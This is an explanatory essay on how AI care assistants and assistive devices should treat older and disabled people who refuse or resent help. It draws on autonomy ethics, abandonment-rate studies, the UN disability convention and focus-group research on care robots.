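# Care assistants and the autonomy of people who resent needing help

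## Dependence, autonomy and today's care assistants

Care assistants are AI systems, such as robots, tabletop voice devices and chatbots, that help people with daily living, health or company. Developers design them mainly for older and disabled people, many of whom do not want them. Some decline the assistant, some put it away, and others keep using it but resent it. How an assistant should treat these people is partly an engineering problem, but it is also part of an older debate in the ethics of care about what it means to be independent when one needs help.

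*The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a household in Durham, New Hampshire, that gives a fair picture of the technology. Brian Marquis, 59, has dementia and a traumatic brain injury from a car crash in 2012. His wife Brenda, also 59, uses a motorised wheelchair and looks after him. Their second service dog had died and they could not find enough home aides, so she wrote to Momotaz Begum, a robotics professor at the University of New Hampshire, to ask about robotic dogs. The robot that arrived was a Stretch 4, a wheeled machine that people compare to a coat rack. The Californian company Hello Robot makes it, and a laboratory at the university runs it with money from the National Institute on Aging.

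The couple call the robot Robbie. Several times a day it leaves its charging station, rolls into the living room and prompts Brian to exercise, telling him to answer yes or no. When he says yes, the screen that serves as its face switches to a workout video and he follows along. It also reminds him to eat lunch and drink water. A care protocol on the wall lists the rest: meal and medicine reminders, an evening routine, and short washing prompts that start only after he has gone into the bathroom. Brian told O'Brien that he had never been into technology, then realised that he could not remember to wash his face, and that the robot "just really kind of set me free almost". Brenda used to order groceries online because she was afraid to leave him for long, but now she can go out for them.

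The Marquises sought help and like what they got, so theirs is an easy case, but it still raises difficulties. O'Brien does not report what the robot does when Brian answers no, or whether refusing lunch carries as much weight as refusing exercise. Brenda's trip to the shop depends on Brian following the schedule. A man with dementia may also refuse for good reasons, or for reasons he would no longer stand by ten minutes later.

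### What care assistants can do in 2026

Few people have a Stretch. O'Brien says that for many older adults, the nearest thing to a care robot is a speaker with a voice assistant such as Alexa, which can remind them to take a pill but cannot fetch it. Tabletop machines such as ElliQ add a swivelling body and are designed for company, but they cannot move around a home either. Begum wants to take work off the caregiver, and she finds both kinds of device too limited for that because a caregiver does far more than keep someone company.

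Chatbots and the newer voice assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies. An (2025), in *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction*, notes that these models give more nuanced answers than earlier rule-based programs, and that researchers have explored AI agents for health tasks including medication, preventive care and disease management. A chatbot offers information and conversation, but a person still has to do physical tasks such as cooking lunch.

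Pet-like companions are another type of care assistant. In May 2026 Colin Angle, who used to run the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, unveiled a furry prototype called Familiar. Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*, describes it as a companion whose personality develops as the owner's relationship with it deepens. Sweatman (2026), in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*, reports that companion robots are already spreading among older people and that some US states subsidise them through public health-care programmes.

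Physical help is much scarcer. The Stretch 4 robot, which costs nearly $30,000, can pick up a water bottle, hold it while someone drinks through a straw, and help a person read the small print on a prescription. Humanoid robots are still far from useful in most homes, and one that trips could injure a person who cannot get out of its way. Robots that feed people, dress them or turn them in bed are still being researched. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports on an October 2026 forum where Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee of Cornell University presented a feeding robot that had worked in a home for a month, and Tamon Miyake of Waseda University presented work on humanoids that dress people and change their posture.

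The products people can buy don't match the help they ask for. At the same forum, Kim Young-sun of Kyung Hee University reported a survey of 104 people aged 65 and over living in the community. The help they most wanted from a robot was a safety check while they bathe or use the bathroom (32.7%). Help getting to the bathroom at night and a response to lapses such as gas left on or a door left unlocked tied for second (30.8% each). A speaker on the kitchen table does little to meet most of these needs. Among 115 nursing-home workers, the most common wish (39.1%) was for a machine that walks with residents and keeps them from falling.

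About two in five of the same older people expected to find a robot difficult to use, 31.7% disliked the thought of one touching their bodies, and 29.8% worried that fewer people would come to see them. The samples are small, and the answers probably reflect expectation more than experience, since few such robots are on sale. But the pattern is a problem for designers, because people most want help in the bathroom, where being touched or watched by a machine is also hardest to accept.

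### Needing help and having a say

Dependence means needing another person or a machine to do something. A dependent person can still be in charge, as a taxi passenger depends on the driver but picks the destination. Yet people, including professionals, confuse depending on someone with losing control. In the interviews behind *Older adult health and primary care*, a nurse described autonomy as shopping, paying bills and showering without depending on anyone, while a geriatrician held that someone who depends physically on another person keeps the full ability to decide about her own life. Care home residents seem to agree with the geriatrician at least some of the time. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* sorts 84 pieces of qualitative data and puts 18 of them under "autonomous reliance", separate from the 27 about being controlled.

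The standard tool for separating these ideas comes from the ethicist Bart Collopy. His 1988 paper in *The Gerontologist* set out six polarities within autonomy in long-term care and used case studies to show how each can cause ethical trouble in practice. Later researchers most often took up the distinction between making a decision and carrying it out. *On autonomy and participation in rehabilitation* (Cardol, de Jong and Ward, 2002) defines decisional autonomy as the ability to make decisions without external restraint, and executional autonomy as the ability to act as one wishes.

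A woman who can no longer button her clothes because of arthritis has lost executional autonomy over getting dressed. She keeps her decisional autonomy if she tells the aide which blouse she wants and which sleeve to start with, and has the collar redone when it sits badly. An aide who picks the blouse to save time takes away some of the decisional autonomy that the arthritis had not affected.

*How older adults with physical impairments maintain their autonomy in nursing homes* (van Loon, Janssen and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which a researcher spent about three hours with each of 17 residents in two Dutch care units, writing down what happened. One woman, after the nurse had finished her morning care, asked whether her hair was properly combed at the neck and sent the nurse for her handbag. Another was content to let a daughter who came every day choose her clothes. Collopy's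 scheme also counts delegating a choice in this way as a form of autonomy. A third said she felt unwell, did not want a shower and wanted to stay in bed. The nurse answered that it was Friday, took away the blankets and tried to put a slipper on her foot. She kicked it off, and the nurse put it on anyway. All three women depended on someone, but only the third was denied a say in her care.

Van Loon and colleagues conclude that residents could maintain their autonomy only when staff, family or friends responded to their signals. This is hard for a machine to do. A prompt that accepts only yes or no can't register "later" or a kicked slipper as a response. According to the review *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care*, residents' sense of their own autonomy depended mainly on daily activities and hardly at all on rare, large decisions such as treatment at the end of life.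 Robbie's protocol covers lunch, water and washing, which are among those daily activities.

Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. It is soft when the choice is uninformed or the person is not competent to make it, and hard when the choice is informed and the person is competent. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Maitland, 2012) describes Mrs White, an 83-year-old widow who has broken a hip and lives alone with two cats and her late husband's boxes of books. She turns down both extra hours of home help and a move to assisted living. Suppose she wrongly believed that extra help would mean giving up the cats. A nurse who declined to act on her refusal until Mrs White had the facts would be practising soft paternalism. Moving her out against her will when she fully understood her situation would be hard paternalism, even if she would be much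 safer in the new place.

A great deal then depends on competence, which is difficult to judge. *Autonomy, Competence, and Informed Consent in Long Term Care* (Altman, Parmelee and Smyer, 1992) explains that American law lets others restrain a foolish choice if the person is not competent to make it, but not if they are. Courts increasingly treat competence as a matter of degree and tie it to the decision at hand. For example, a woman who cannot legally manage her own affairs may still be able to decide whether surgeons amputate her leg. Carers both underestimate and overestimate competence. Collopy, whom Maitland quotes, warned that they mistake physical frailty for cognitive frailty. But in a study of a veterans' nursing home that Altman and colleagues cite, physicians judged 77% of residents capable of consenting to dental treatment, while only a third got a perfect score on a test of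 that capacity. A perfect score is a high bar, so the true error was probably smaller than the gap. Neither a diagnosis of dementia nor the fluency of his refusal is enough to show whether Brian Marquis is competent to refuse exercise.

### Four dimensions of autonomy with a machine

Collopy wrote about human carers. An extends the question to AI agents and divides older people's autonomy into four dimensions, building on a review by the design researcher Miso Kim.

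- Decision-making autonomy is the freedom to make informed choices when dealing with the agent. In one study that An cites, low-income older adults would accept health recommendations from a conversational agent, given what doctors cost, so long as it indicated that the advice came from validated sources.
- Goal-oriented autonomy is the ability to use the agent for ends of one's own. An's example is gathering financial information for retirement.
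- Control autonomy covers the settings. People wanted to adjust exercise reminders so as not to feel monitored or pressured, and to manage what the agent records and passes on. One person was happy for agents to talk to others, provided the message was "I'm a happy person".
- Social responsibility autonomy is the ability to fit the agent responsibly into a life among other people, for instance in a nursing home, or in the balance between talking to it and seeing friends face to face. An reviewed the research on conversational agents for older adults' health and found no study that explicitly addressed this dimension.

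Goal-oriented autonomy adds to the distinction between deciding and carrying out. Kim defines it as the ability to use available resources to reach self-directed goals, and both a robot and a paid aide are resources. Brian cannot reliably remember to wash, but he does wash when prompted, and he says he wants to. On Kim's definition that is autonomy, even though he would not manage the task alone. It is less clear whether every item on the wall chart is a goal of his. The dimension that An found empty also matters in this flat, because Brenda's afternoon out depends on Brian's routine, and an assessment of him alone would miss her.

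Engineers also use "autonomy" to mean how much a machine does without a person's instruction. A more autonomous machine can leave its user with less autonomy. An gives the example of looking up health information. An agent with low autonomy waits for a question and searches where the user tells it to. An agent with high autonomy recommends topics the user didn't ask about, picks sources from past searches and highlights the parts it predicts will interest her. This saves her effort but shifts some decisions to the software. A woman who needs a robot to hold her water bottle could therefore keep all her decisional autonomy while a woman with full use of her hands loses some to a chatbot.

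Many of the older adults in the research that An summarises preferred reactive agents, which help when asked, to anticipatory ones, which help unasked. Some liked reminders but insisted on being able to switch them off.

The designer of a care assistant therefore has to decide when it should press help on a person who has said no. The person may miss lunch if it never presses, and may stop using it if it presses too often. The designer also has to decide how the assistant should withdraw help when the person can manage more or the money runs out. The University of New Hampshire's *UNH Awarded $2.8 Million to Develop Robots* announces a five-year grant for developing and testing dementia-care robots, and dementia can last longer than that. Finally, the designer has to decide which kinds of reliance the assistant should avoid creating. Brian is glad of the washing prompts, so they are a good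 candidate for endorsed reliance, the kind a person would approve of after thinking it over with good information. He might think differently about a habit of staying in his chair until the robot came.

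## How often people reject helpful devices, and why

Care assistants are so new that hardly anyone has counted how many people give them up. Most of the evidence concerns older assistive technology, such as hearing aids, walking frames and wheelchairs. Abandonment means that someone stops using a device they have obtained, for whatever reason, and refusal means never taking one up. Papers often don't distinguish between the two, which may explain the best-known number in the field.

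### The 1993 survey and newer rates

*Predictors of Assistive Technology Abandonment* (Phillips and Zhao, 1993) surveyed 227 American adults with various disabilities about how they had chosen, obtained and used their devices. The respondents had completely abandoned 29.3% of their devices. They gave up mobility aids more often than other kinds, and they were most likely to abandon a device in the first year or after five years of use.

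People were more likely to abandon a device if nobody had considered their opinion when selecting it, if it had been easy to get, if it performed badly, or if their needs had changed. *Assistive Technology Abandonment* (Petrie, Carmien and Lewis, 2018) reports that changed needs had the strongest association. Easy access may lead to abandonment because some people receive devices they never wanted, such as a free bath seat when they go home from hospital. People more often kept devices they had helped to choose, which is a matter of decisional autonomy. But a survey can't show that having a say made the difference, because people who already want a device probably speak up more when someone is selecting it.

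Atlas of Science's *How much does abandonment of assistive technology cost Italy’s national health service?* reports general agreement that about 30% of users have abandoned a device one year after receiving it, and says that this rate now serves as the line between low and high abandonment. Spiliotopoulou, Atwal and McIntyre (2017) give a similar figure in *The use of evidence-based guidance to enable reliable and accurate measurements*. Phillips and Zhao's 29.3% does not support this one-year figure, because they also counted devices that people had abandoned after many years.

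Newer studies mostly give lower rates. Jiménez-Arberas and Díez (2021) interviewed deaf and hard-of-hearing people in Spain for *Psychosocial Impact of Assistive Devices and Other Technologies*, and a year later asked those with hearing aids or cochlear implants whether they still used them. *Predisposition to the Use/Non-Use of Mobility Aids in People with Neurological Impairment* (Jiménez Arberas, Pousada García and Ordoñez Fernández, 2026) covers 80 owners of mobility aids, half of whom had had a stroke. *Abandonment of assistive products* (2018) reports on face-to-face interviews with users of a single rehabilitation centre. Other rates come from studies cited in *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke* (Ro, An and colleagues, 2026) and *From abandonment to adoption* (Barak Ventura, Hamilton-Fletcher and Rizzo, 2026), which is about blindness and low vision.

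| Devices | Abandoned | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Devices from Italy's national health service, within seven months | 17.9% of 749 users | Survey cited by Ro and colleagues |
| Hearing aids, after a year | 25 of 137 users (18%) | Jiménez-Arberas and Díez |
| Cochlear implants, after a year | 6 of 30 users (20%) | Jiménez-Arberas and Díez |
| Mobility aids, neurological conditions | 14 of 80 users (17.5%) | Jiménez Arberas and colleagues |
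| Products from one rehabilitation centre | 19.4% | *Abandonment of assistive products* |
| Magnifiers, filters and similar low-vision aids, after three months | 17% of devices | Study cited by Barak Ventura and colleagues |
| Devices prescribed in an inpatient rehabilitation unit, after three months | 42 of 128 devices (33%) | Study cited by Ro and colleagues |

Most of these figures fall between 17% and 20%. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since some studies counted people and others counted devices, and they covered periods from three months to a year or had no fixed period. Of the Italians who had abandoned a device, 40% had never used it, so strictly speaking they had refused it.

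Asking whether people still use a device also doesn't show how often they use it. Gitlin, Schemm and Landsberg, in *Factors Predicting Assistive Device Use in the Home by Older People*, followed 86 patients aged 55 or over who left hospital with 642 devices between them after a stroke, an orthopaedic problem or an amputation. The patients used only half of the devices "frequently to always". Those who used a device in the first month tended to keep using it, and those who had expected in hospital to use their devices were more likely to do so at home. This suggests that whether people use a device is largely settled very early, perhaps before they have tried it at home.

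The results also differ on which devices people give up. People at the rehabilitation centre abandoned wheelchairs least, but Riemer-Reiss and Wacker, in *Assistive Technology Use and Abandonment among College Students with Disabilities*, found that wheelchairs were the mobility aid students had abandoned most. Their 53 students had given up 51 devices, none of them for hearing. Only a fifth of the students they tried to reach took part, and few of those used hearing devices, so the study is weak evidence about any one device.

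### Where the 78% for hearing aids comes from

Hearing aids have a bad reputation largely because of one figure, an abandonment rate of up to 78%. Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2018 that studies had reported rates that high. Jiménez-Arberas and Díez repeated the figure in 2021, and Barak Ventura and colleagues gave it as the "contemporary" rate in January 2026.

Petrie and colleagues credit the figure to a 1999 conference paper by Martin and McCormack and the 1996 edition of Marcia Scherer's book *Living in the State of Stuck*. Barak Ventura and colleagues cite the book's 2005 edition, so the rate they present as contemporary is more than twenty years old. None of the three later papers states how many people the figure covers, how long they had owned their hearing aids or what counted as giving one up. The words "up to" also mean that the figure is the highest reported rate, so it is a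 poor guide to the usual one.

It is therefore unclear what the 78% measures, and direct counts are far lower. McCormack and Fortnum's *Why do people fitted with hearing aids not wear them?* reports that between 4.7% and 24% of people who receive hearing aids do not wear them. It also identifies fifteen different methods of assessing use, which may explain some of the variation. The Spanish rate of 18% after a year falls within that range.

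The 78% figure may be a refusal rate that somebody mistook for an abandonment rate. Jiménez-Arberas and Díez cite a World Health Organization estimate that only 17% of the people who would benefit from a hearing aid use one. The shortfall ranges from 77% in Europe to 90% in Africa, and it includes people who have never owned a hearing aid. The United States has a similar but smaller shortfall. AudiologyOnline reports, from the MarkeTrak consumer survey, that adoption had been rising since 1997 and went from 30.2% in 2015 to 39.1% in 2025. This suggests that roughly 70% or more of the people with hearing difficulty had no hearing aid in the late 1990s, so 78% would be an unremarkable refusal rate for that period but an extraordinary abandonment rate. Although this account of the number's origin is a guess, the number is not reliable evidence that four in five people who get a hearing aid stop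 wearing it.

### Recovery, poor fit, changed needs and rejection

Even a careful abandonment rate combines people who stopped using a device for very different reasons. A man whose leg has recovered puts his walking frame in the garage. A woman who still needs a bath chair gives hers up because the bathroom is too small or because she can't afford a replacement. Someone else needs different help because an illness has progressed, or switches because a better product has come along. Petrie and colleagues describe blind people replacing dedicated colour detectors with smartphone apps as a good type of abandonment. And some people reject a device that works and that they could use, because of what they think using it implies about them. Only this last group resents the device in the sense most relevant here, and a single percentage doesn't show how large the group is.

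Ro and colleagues interviewed ten stroke survivors in the Seoul region, visiting each twice at home and going through every device they had used since the stroke, which was nearly 14 years earlier on average. The records add up to 109 cases of a person using a type of device, 58 of which had ended. A survey that asked only whether people still used their devices would therefore find an abandonment rate of 53%, much higher than Phillips and Zhao's. Yet none of the recorded reasons for stopping was shame or stigma.

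Nine people had used the hospital's standing frames, which hold a person upright during therapy, and all nine had stopped. Some had improved, some found the frames too expensive or bulky for a home, and one still felt they needed a frame after discharge but could not get one. All five people who had used walkers had stopped because they could now walk better. Eight of the ten manual wheelchair users had stopped because they had recovered, had a powered wheelchair, had worn-out tyres or, in one case, had chosen to practise walking instead. All eight people with powered wheelchairs still used theirs.

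Poor fit explains much of the rest. All three people with a shoulder support stopped wearing it because the weight of the arm hurt their neck and shoulder. One person cut away part of an ankle brace that got in the way of walking, found the altered brace uncomfortable and threw it out. Both owners of powered scooters gave them up because of kerbs. Others wanted to keep their grab rails or pressure-relief cushions but found it too much trouble to reapply for public support when these wore out.

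The researchers recorded only two psychological cases, and both were refusals. In each, a person had not bought an arm brace they were thought to need because using one made them feel bad. The notes do not specify whether the reason was the brace's looks, discomfort or what it signified.

Ro and colleagues use "abandonment" for cases where a device doesn't suit the person or their surroundings, and "discontinuation" for cases where the person no longer needs it. The distinction is useful but hard to apply. With standing frames, for example, recovery, cost and size came up together as reasons for non-use. A larger study they cite, of 128 prescribed devices, provides a rough estimate of the proportions. About half of the non-use there resulted from functional improvement, and the rest from disagreements between clinicians and users about how useful a device was and how it looked.

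Ten people are too few to represent everyone. The sample excluded the most severely disabled people, who are less likely to recover enough to stop needing their devices, and most participants had normal or near-normal cognition. In a progressive disease, recovery would explain much less of the disuse, and the share of people who reject a device because of what it implies could be larger.

### Evidence of resentment

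The best evidence that people resent devices comes from research on hearing aids. In *The Stigma of Hearing Loss*, a scoping review of 14 studies of older adults, by far the most common concern in the interviews was being seen as "old or senile". Worries about visibility or appearance appeared in eight of the studies, and worries that peers would think the wearer less intelligent or adequate appeared in seven. The nursing researcher Margaret Wallhagen interviewed people with hearing loss over a year and connected stigma with changes in how they saw themselves, with ageism and with vanity. Some of them said a hearing aid would make them look old or unattractive.

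People can also hold these views about themselves without hearing them from others. *Self-stigma and age-related hearing loss* reports self-stigma among 11 interviewees with an average age of 81, who associated hearing loss with being old and stupid. An assistant that tells such a person nobody will notice the device would not address how they see themselves.

Larger surveys suggest that these feelings are common. *Stigma of hearing loss and the use of hearing aids among adults* surveyed 403 people. About half (50.6%) agreed that having to wear a hearing aid would embarrass them, and 40.9% that people would probably think them a bit stupid. But embarrassment does not always lead to refusal. In *Using attribution theory to explore the reasons adults with hearing loss do not use their hearing aids*, one woman says that wearing hers is a little embarrassing, and that her audiologist found some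 to match her hair colour. Another woman, when she learned of her hearing loss, told the person who suggested hearing aids "No!" because she was only 20.

Her answer fits a survey of 4,226 Americans, cited in the scoping review, in which people over 75 were about four times as likely to own hearing aids as those aged 21 to 44. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for income and degree of hearing loss. If fear of looking old were the main obstacle, one might expect the oldest people to be the most reluctant. Perhaps a device that signals old age is hardest to accept for someone who does not feel old yet, and easier once friends have one too.

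The evidence on other devices is thinner. Gitlin, Luborsky and Schemm, in *Emerging Concerns of Older Stroke Patients About Assistive Device Use*, asked 103 stroke patients in rehabilitation what they thought of their devices. The patients had concerns about how the devices worked, the social consequences of using them, and what using them meant. Starting to use a device put patients in a dilemma because they faced conflicting beliefs and expectations. For instance, a therapist may tell a patient that a cane will make her independent when she has always thought of canes as a sign of dependence.

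Some people may leave a device unused because they have not accepted the disability behind it. *Usability, occupational performance and satisfaction evaluation of a smart environment* (Sime, Bissoli and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that lets people with severe motor disabilities control the television, fan and lights with their eyes. The researchers installed it in six Brazilian homes for a week, and two of the six people never used it. The researchers thought that not accepting the disability and a lack of social support might have influenced the results. The other four liked the system. One man was glad of not having to ask anybody to turn up the volume, though a caregiver still had to switch on the computer and position it for him.

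Feelings about a device can also predict whether a person will keep it. At the first interview, Jiménez-Arberas and Díez had people rate how their device affected their competence, willingness to take part in things and self-esteem, on a scale from −3 to +3. The effect on self-esteem averaged +1.15. Hearing-aid users who gave lower self-esteem ratings were much more likely to have stopped using their device a year later (a correlation of −0.63). The link was stronger for cochlear implants (−0.77), though only six people had given those up. Because the ratings came first, they can't be explained by people criticising a device they had already abandoned. It is less clear that the ratings measured shame, because the self-esteem items also cover confidence and emotional wellbeing. A hearing aid that whistles could lower both in someone who doesn't mind looking old.

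The later Spanish study of mobility aids offers only weak support for this. Jiménez Arberas and colleagues found that non-use was associated with often being angry, often being frustrated or overwhelmed, and hoping to go to school or work. But their questionnaire has 66 items, and at the usual threshold about three would show an association by chance. When they compared users with non-users directly, they found no significant differences on any item.

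A prospective study cited by Ro and colleagues followed people who had received grab rails and aids for bathing, using the toilet and dressing. Negative perceptions of disability and having had a choice were both strongly related to whether people used the devices at home. Neither was in the final statistical model, which instead included how people perceived the device itself, whether they were anxious and whether they could remember their training. Feelings about disability may therefore affect use partly through more ordinary things, such as how closely a person listens when the therapist explains the bath board.

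### How far to trust the reasons people give

Most of this evidence comes from asking people for their reasons, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is put. In the Korean national disability survey that Ro and colleagues use, 39.9% of people with brain lesion disabilities who did not use a device they owned said it was unsuitable for them, 23.1% said their surroundings made it difficult to use, and 22.5% said their body had changed. The published categories also include broken devices and not knowing how to operate them, but not embarrassment, so a man who hated being seen with his walker would have had to choose "not suitable" or "other". The hearing-aid survey, by contrast, offered people ready-made statements about embarrassment, which are easy to agree with. Neither survey can establish how often embarrassment is the reason people leave a device unused.

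Caregivers also joined Ro and colleagues' interviews when available, and the interviewers resolved any disagreement on the spot and recorded a single joint answer. The researchers acknowledge that people might overstate their independence in front of the relative who looks after them. Someone might also say he no longer needed a walker when he had never learned to use it properly, and the researchers could not distinguish the two cases. Memories of a decision from a decade or more ago are unlikely to preserve a passing feeling of humiliation, so the near absence of stigma in these accounts is weaker evidence than it first appears.

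Hearing Health Foundation's *‘A Mindset Issue’* reports on a British survey of why people delay getting hearing aids. The top reasons, each cited by 63% as at least somewhat a reason, were that they heard well enough in most situations and that hearing aids were uncomfortable. Paul Surridge, who chairs the trade body BIHIMA, concluded that the obstacle was a mindset shaped by stigma, "whether people realize it or not". He may be right about some people, but his industry sells hearing aids, and no answer a customer could give would count against his explanation. An assistant built on the same assumption would attribute every refusal to stigma, whatever reason the person gave.

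Practical obstacles explain much of the refusal. Discover Magazine's *Some People Who Need Hearing Aids Never Wear Them* describes a 2024 study of 332 people aged 50 or over with hearing loss in Australia, Britain and the United States, 65% of whom did not wear hearing aids. About 31% of the non-users said they couldn't afford them, and a third thought they didn't need them because nobody had told them they had a problem. But some said hearing aids would make them feel old. Some people in the interviews about unused hearing aids simply forgot to put them in.

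The reasons people give for not using a device are most informative about things they can observe, such as the width of a bathroom or the price of a replacement. They can also show that people are embarrassed and what embarrasses them, but they are poor evidence of how much non-use the embarrassment causes. Petrie and colleagues propose questioning people closer to the time they use the device. Their phone app prompts users of mobility aids seven times a day to report what they are doing, whether they are using the device and whether it is giving them trouble. The questions also cover mood, with "ashamed", "hostile" and "upset" among the listed options. These data could show whether people feel more ashamed when they are using a wheelchair, but by 2018 the researchers had only piloted the app.

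### What is known about AI tools

There are no good abandonment rates for AI care assistants. Barak Ventura and colleagues looked at AI tools for people who are blind or have low vision, such as the phone apps Be My Eyes and Seeing AI, which describe what the camera sees. In one study they cite, 87% of people with visual impairments wanted to use AI assistants. The evidence they found on abandonment was mostly anecdotal. It suggests that people drop digital apps about as often as hearing aids, or more often, but the comparison relies on the doubtful 78%. The researchers warn that many claims about people abandoning AI tools are untested inferences.

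Developers now release assistive tools faster than they can test them with users, and many apps come with no training. Meta's smart glasses need a stable internet connection for their AI features and have trouble with unfamiliar objects in changing light. As with older devices, people are also less likely to keep using a tool that draws attention to their disability in public. The one voice-operated home control in the Korean interviews failed because the software could not recognise its owner's speech well enough to be useful. Stroke often affects speech, so many of the people a voice assistant is meant for could easily give up on it before they had formed any opinion about what using it implies about them.

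Barak Ventura and colleagues want developers to measure how many people still use a tool after 30, 90 and 365 days. This would be much better than relying on anecdotes, but it would still count together people who stopped because they recovered, the tool fit them poorly, their needs changed or they rejected it. The researchers' definition of abandonment also includes replacing a device with one of a different type. New apps appear constantly, and a blind man who switched to a better tool of a different type would count as a failure.

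They also suggest that AI could monitor usage patterns and offer personalised support to keep people engaged. This would suit someone who stopped using the assistant because she couldn't find the right menu, but it would keep bringing the assistant back to someone who put it away because she disliked having it around.

Sometimes the maker abandons the product. Microsoft discontinued Soundscape, a navigation app for blind people, despite strong support from its users. Toyota put nearly $300 million into a wearable guidance device called BLAID and cancelled it before it went on sale.

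## The view that a user's refusal settles the matter

People turn down help for reasons that an assistant usually can't see. A woman who declines a prompt to walk may be in pain, embarrassed, or watching television. On one view, the assistant doesn't need to know the reason, because she is an adult who has said no and she owes nobody an explanation. Disabled activists, human rights bodies and some ethicists hold versions of this view, although they disagree about who it covers and what its limits are.

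### Independent living and the dignity of risk

The activists' version of this view goes back to the independent living movement, which opened its first centre in Berkeley, California, in 1972. Polio had left Ed Roberts, one of the founders, almost completely paralysed, and he relied on attendants every day. He and his colleagues took independence to mean control over one's own life, including the power to hire, direct and dismiss attendants, rather than doing everything unaided. A man who dresses himself but has to go to bed when the night shift tells him to is not independent in this sense. The movement puts decisional autonomy first and treats executional autonomy as something other people can supply. Refusal is central to this kind of control, since someone who can't send a helper away is not really in charge of the help.

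In the same year, *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (Perske, 1972) gave the view one of its best-known phrases. Perske ran an association in Omaha for people with intellectual disabilities (his title uses the standard term of the time) and had toured services in Denmark and Sweden. He saw a 19-year-old man with Down's syndrome working a punch press that could have crushed his hand, and met a foreman who taught deaf lathe workers to spot a breaking machine by sight. Perske wrote that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety". He thought that staff who remove every such danger damage people's dignity, hold back their development and lower them in the eyes of others.

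Perske's examples support a right to take risks better than they support a right to decline help. In the Stockholm youth clubs he admired, members had to find their own way home from unfamiliar parts of the city, and leaders arranged to be "called away" on outings so that members had to entertain themselves. Perske does not report whether anyone asked the members first. He also wanted people to have a "fair and prudent" share of risk that suited their abilities, which leaves a professional to judge what is prudent. He gives no accident figures, so readers cannot tell how many people were injured using the punch presses he mentions.

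### The UN disability convention

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in force since 2008, makes the person's own wishes the standard. Article 19 gives disabled people an equal right to live in the community and to choose where and with whom they live. Article 12 recognises their legal capacity on an equal basis with others, so the law must treat them as holders of rights whose decisions count.

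In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets Article 12 to mean that when others can't establish what an adult wants, they must look for the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of deciding what is in the person's best interests. The committee says protection against abuse must respect "the right to take risks and make mistakes". It also accepts that some people may not want to use their right to support.

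The committee rejects the competence test that Altman and colleagues describe in American law. It objects that authorities discriminate against disabled people when applying such tests, and that nobody can assess the inner workings of a mind as accurately as the tests require. It says states should help people decide instead of deciding for them. Governments have interpreted Article 12 in widely different ways, and the committee continues to argue for its own interpretation. A compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025) includes a recommendation that North Korea abolish guardianship and all other substituted decision-making.

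The committee was writing about the duties of states, so applying its view to a robotic care assistant takes an extra step. A defender of prompting could also say that urging someone is different from overruling her, since she can still refuse. The committee's test for undue influence is whether there are signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation. A polite second request involves none of these, but a warning that her son will hear about her refusal might.

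### The case for autonomy in robot carers

In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, Sorell and Draper (2014) make a similar case about robots for frail older people who live alone and can make their own decisions. They were working on ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted a robot called the Care-O-bot to fetch things, give reminders and keep people company at home.

The argument starts from how people treat the middle-aged. A man of 50 who depends on his daughter for meals and laundry does not have to give up a friend she disapproves of. Anyone who wants to treat his father differently must point to something about old age that makes people less able to run their own lives. Stiff joints and a worse memory are not enough, because younger people who are immobile or forgetful still decide for themselves. An older person who is not cognitively impaired therefore has the same right as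 other adults "to make their own mistakes and take the consequences".

Sorell and Draper list six values for a care robot: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. They reject putting safety first because not every risk ends in serious injury. If a woman would rather be bruised for a week than use a walker, she should be able to switch off the robot's reminders about it. The robot normally shouldn't report on her to outsiders or let anyone in without her permission. If it detects a flood, it may cut off the water, but it should then ask her, rather than somebody outside the home, what to do next.

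They do allow exceptions. A robot should not drop someone over a balcony on request, since it can't tell whether the request is competent, and it may sometimes have to report a fall against the person's wishes. They would also let a robot refuse to do things that the user could reasonably do for herself. This is harder to reconcile with the rest of their view, and they suggest that it may depend on what she agreed to when the robot arrived. So they presume strongly in favour of the user, and generally place the burden of proof on carers who want to override her.

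### What the assistant should do

These arguments suggest that an assistant should explain once what it is offering and why, and stop if the person says no. It would leave the offer open so that she could accept later without fuss, and it would not tell her daughter, doctor or insurer that she had refused unless she agreed.

The assistant explains only once because a second explanation usually contains nothing new. If it tells a user at two, three and four o'clock that a walk would help her leg, it can only succeed by wearing her down. If the facts change, for instance because a nurse finds an infection, it has a reason to speak again. It may also repeat itself if she has asked it to. Someone who knows she will be reluctant in the afternoon can tell the assistant in the morning to insist, and its persistence then carries out her own decision. The UN committee favours this kind of advance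 planning, provided that the person herself decides when the instruction takes effect and when it ends.

A care assistant that keeps refusals private protects people's freedom to refuse. If saying no to a robot leads to a phone call from a worried son, some people will say yes to avoid the call, and others will lie. *Promising directions for human-robot interactions defined by older adults* (Ostrowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a year of work with 28 older Americans, who were fairly open to reminders but wary of robots that would monitor them or share sensitive information.

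### Robots that urge or refuse

The ACCOMPANY project also asked 21 focus groups in the Netherlands, Britain and France how far a robot should go against its user's wishes. *Can a service robot ... disobey a command?* (Bedaf, Draper and colleagues, 2016) reports on these discussions. The 122 participants were 55 older people, 30 relatives or other unpaid carers, and 37 professionals.

Marie is an invented 78-year-old with leg ulcers that will heal only if she moves around. Her robot suggests several times a day that they walk to the window together. She ignores it because she is afraid of falling and finds walking uncomfortable. She has the robot fetch her water, although the nurse wants her to go with it to the kitchen, and she tells the nurse that she is moving more.

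Most of the older participants thought Marie should stay in control. One said that "if they say 'no' it should be 'no'", and another insisted on the right not to be nagged. But a participant who had spent four months in a chair wanted the robot to be more forthright, because getting up hurts and people need persuading. The professionals broadly agreed that Marie should decide, although some would override her for safety. Two Dutch professionals preferred an agreed walk after her programme, and one thought switching the television off at six would only make her resent exercise more.

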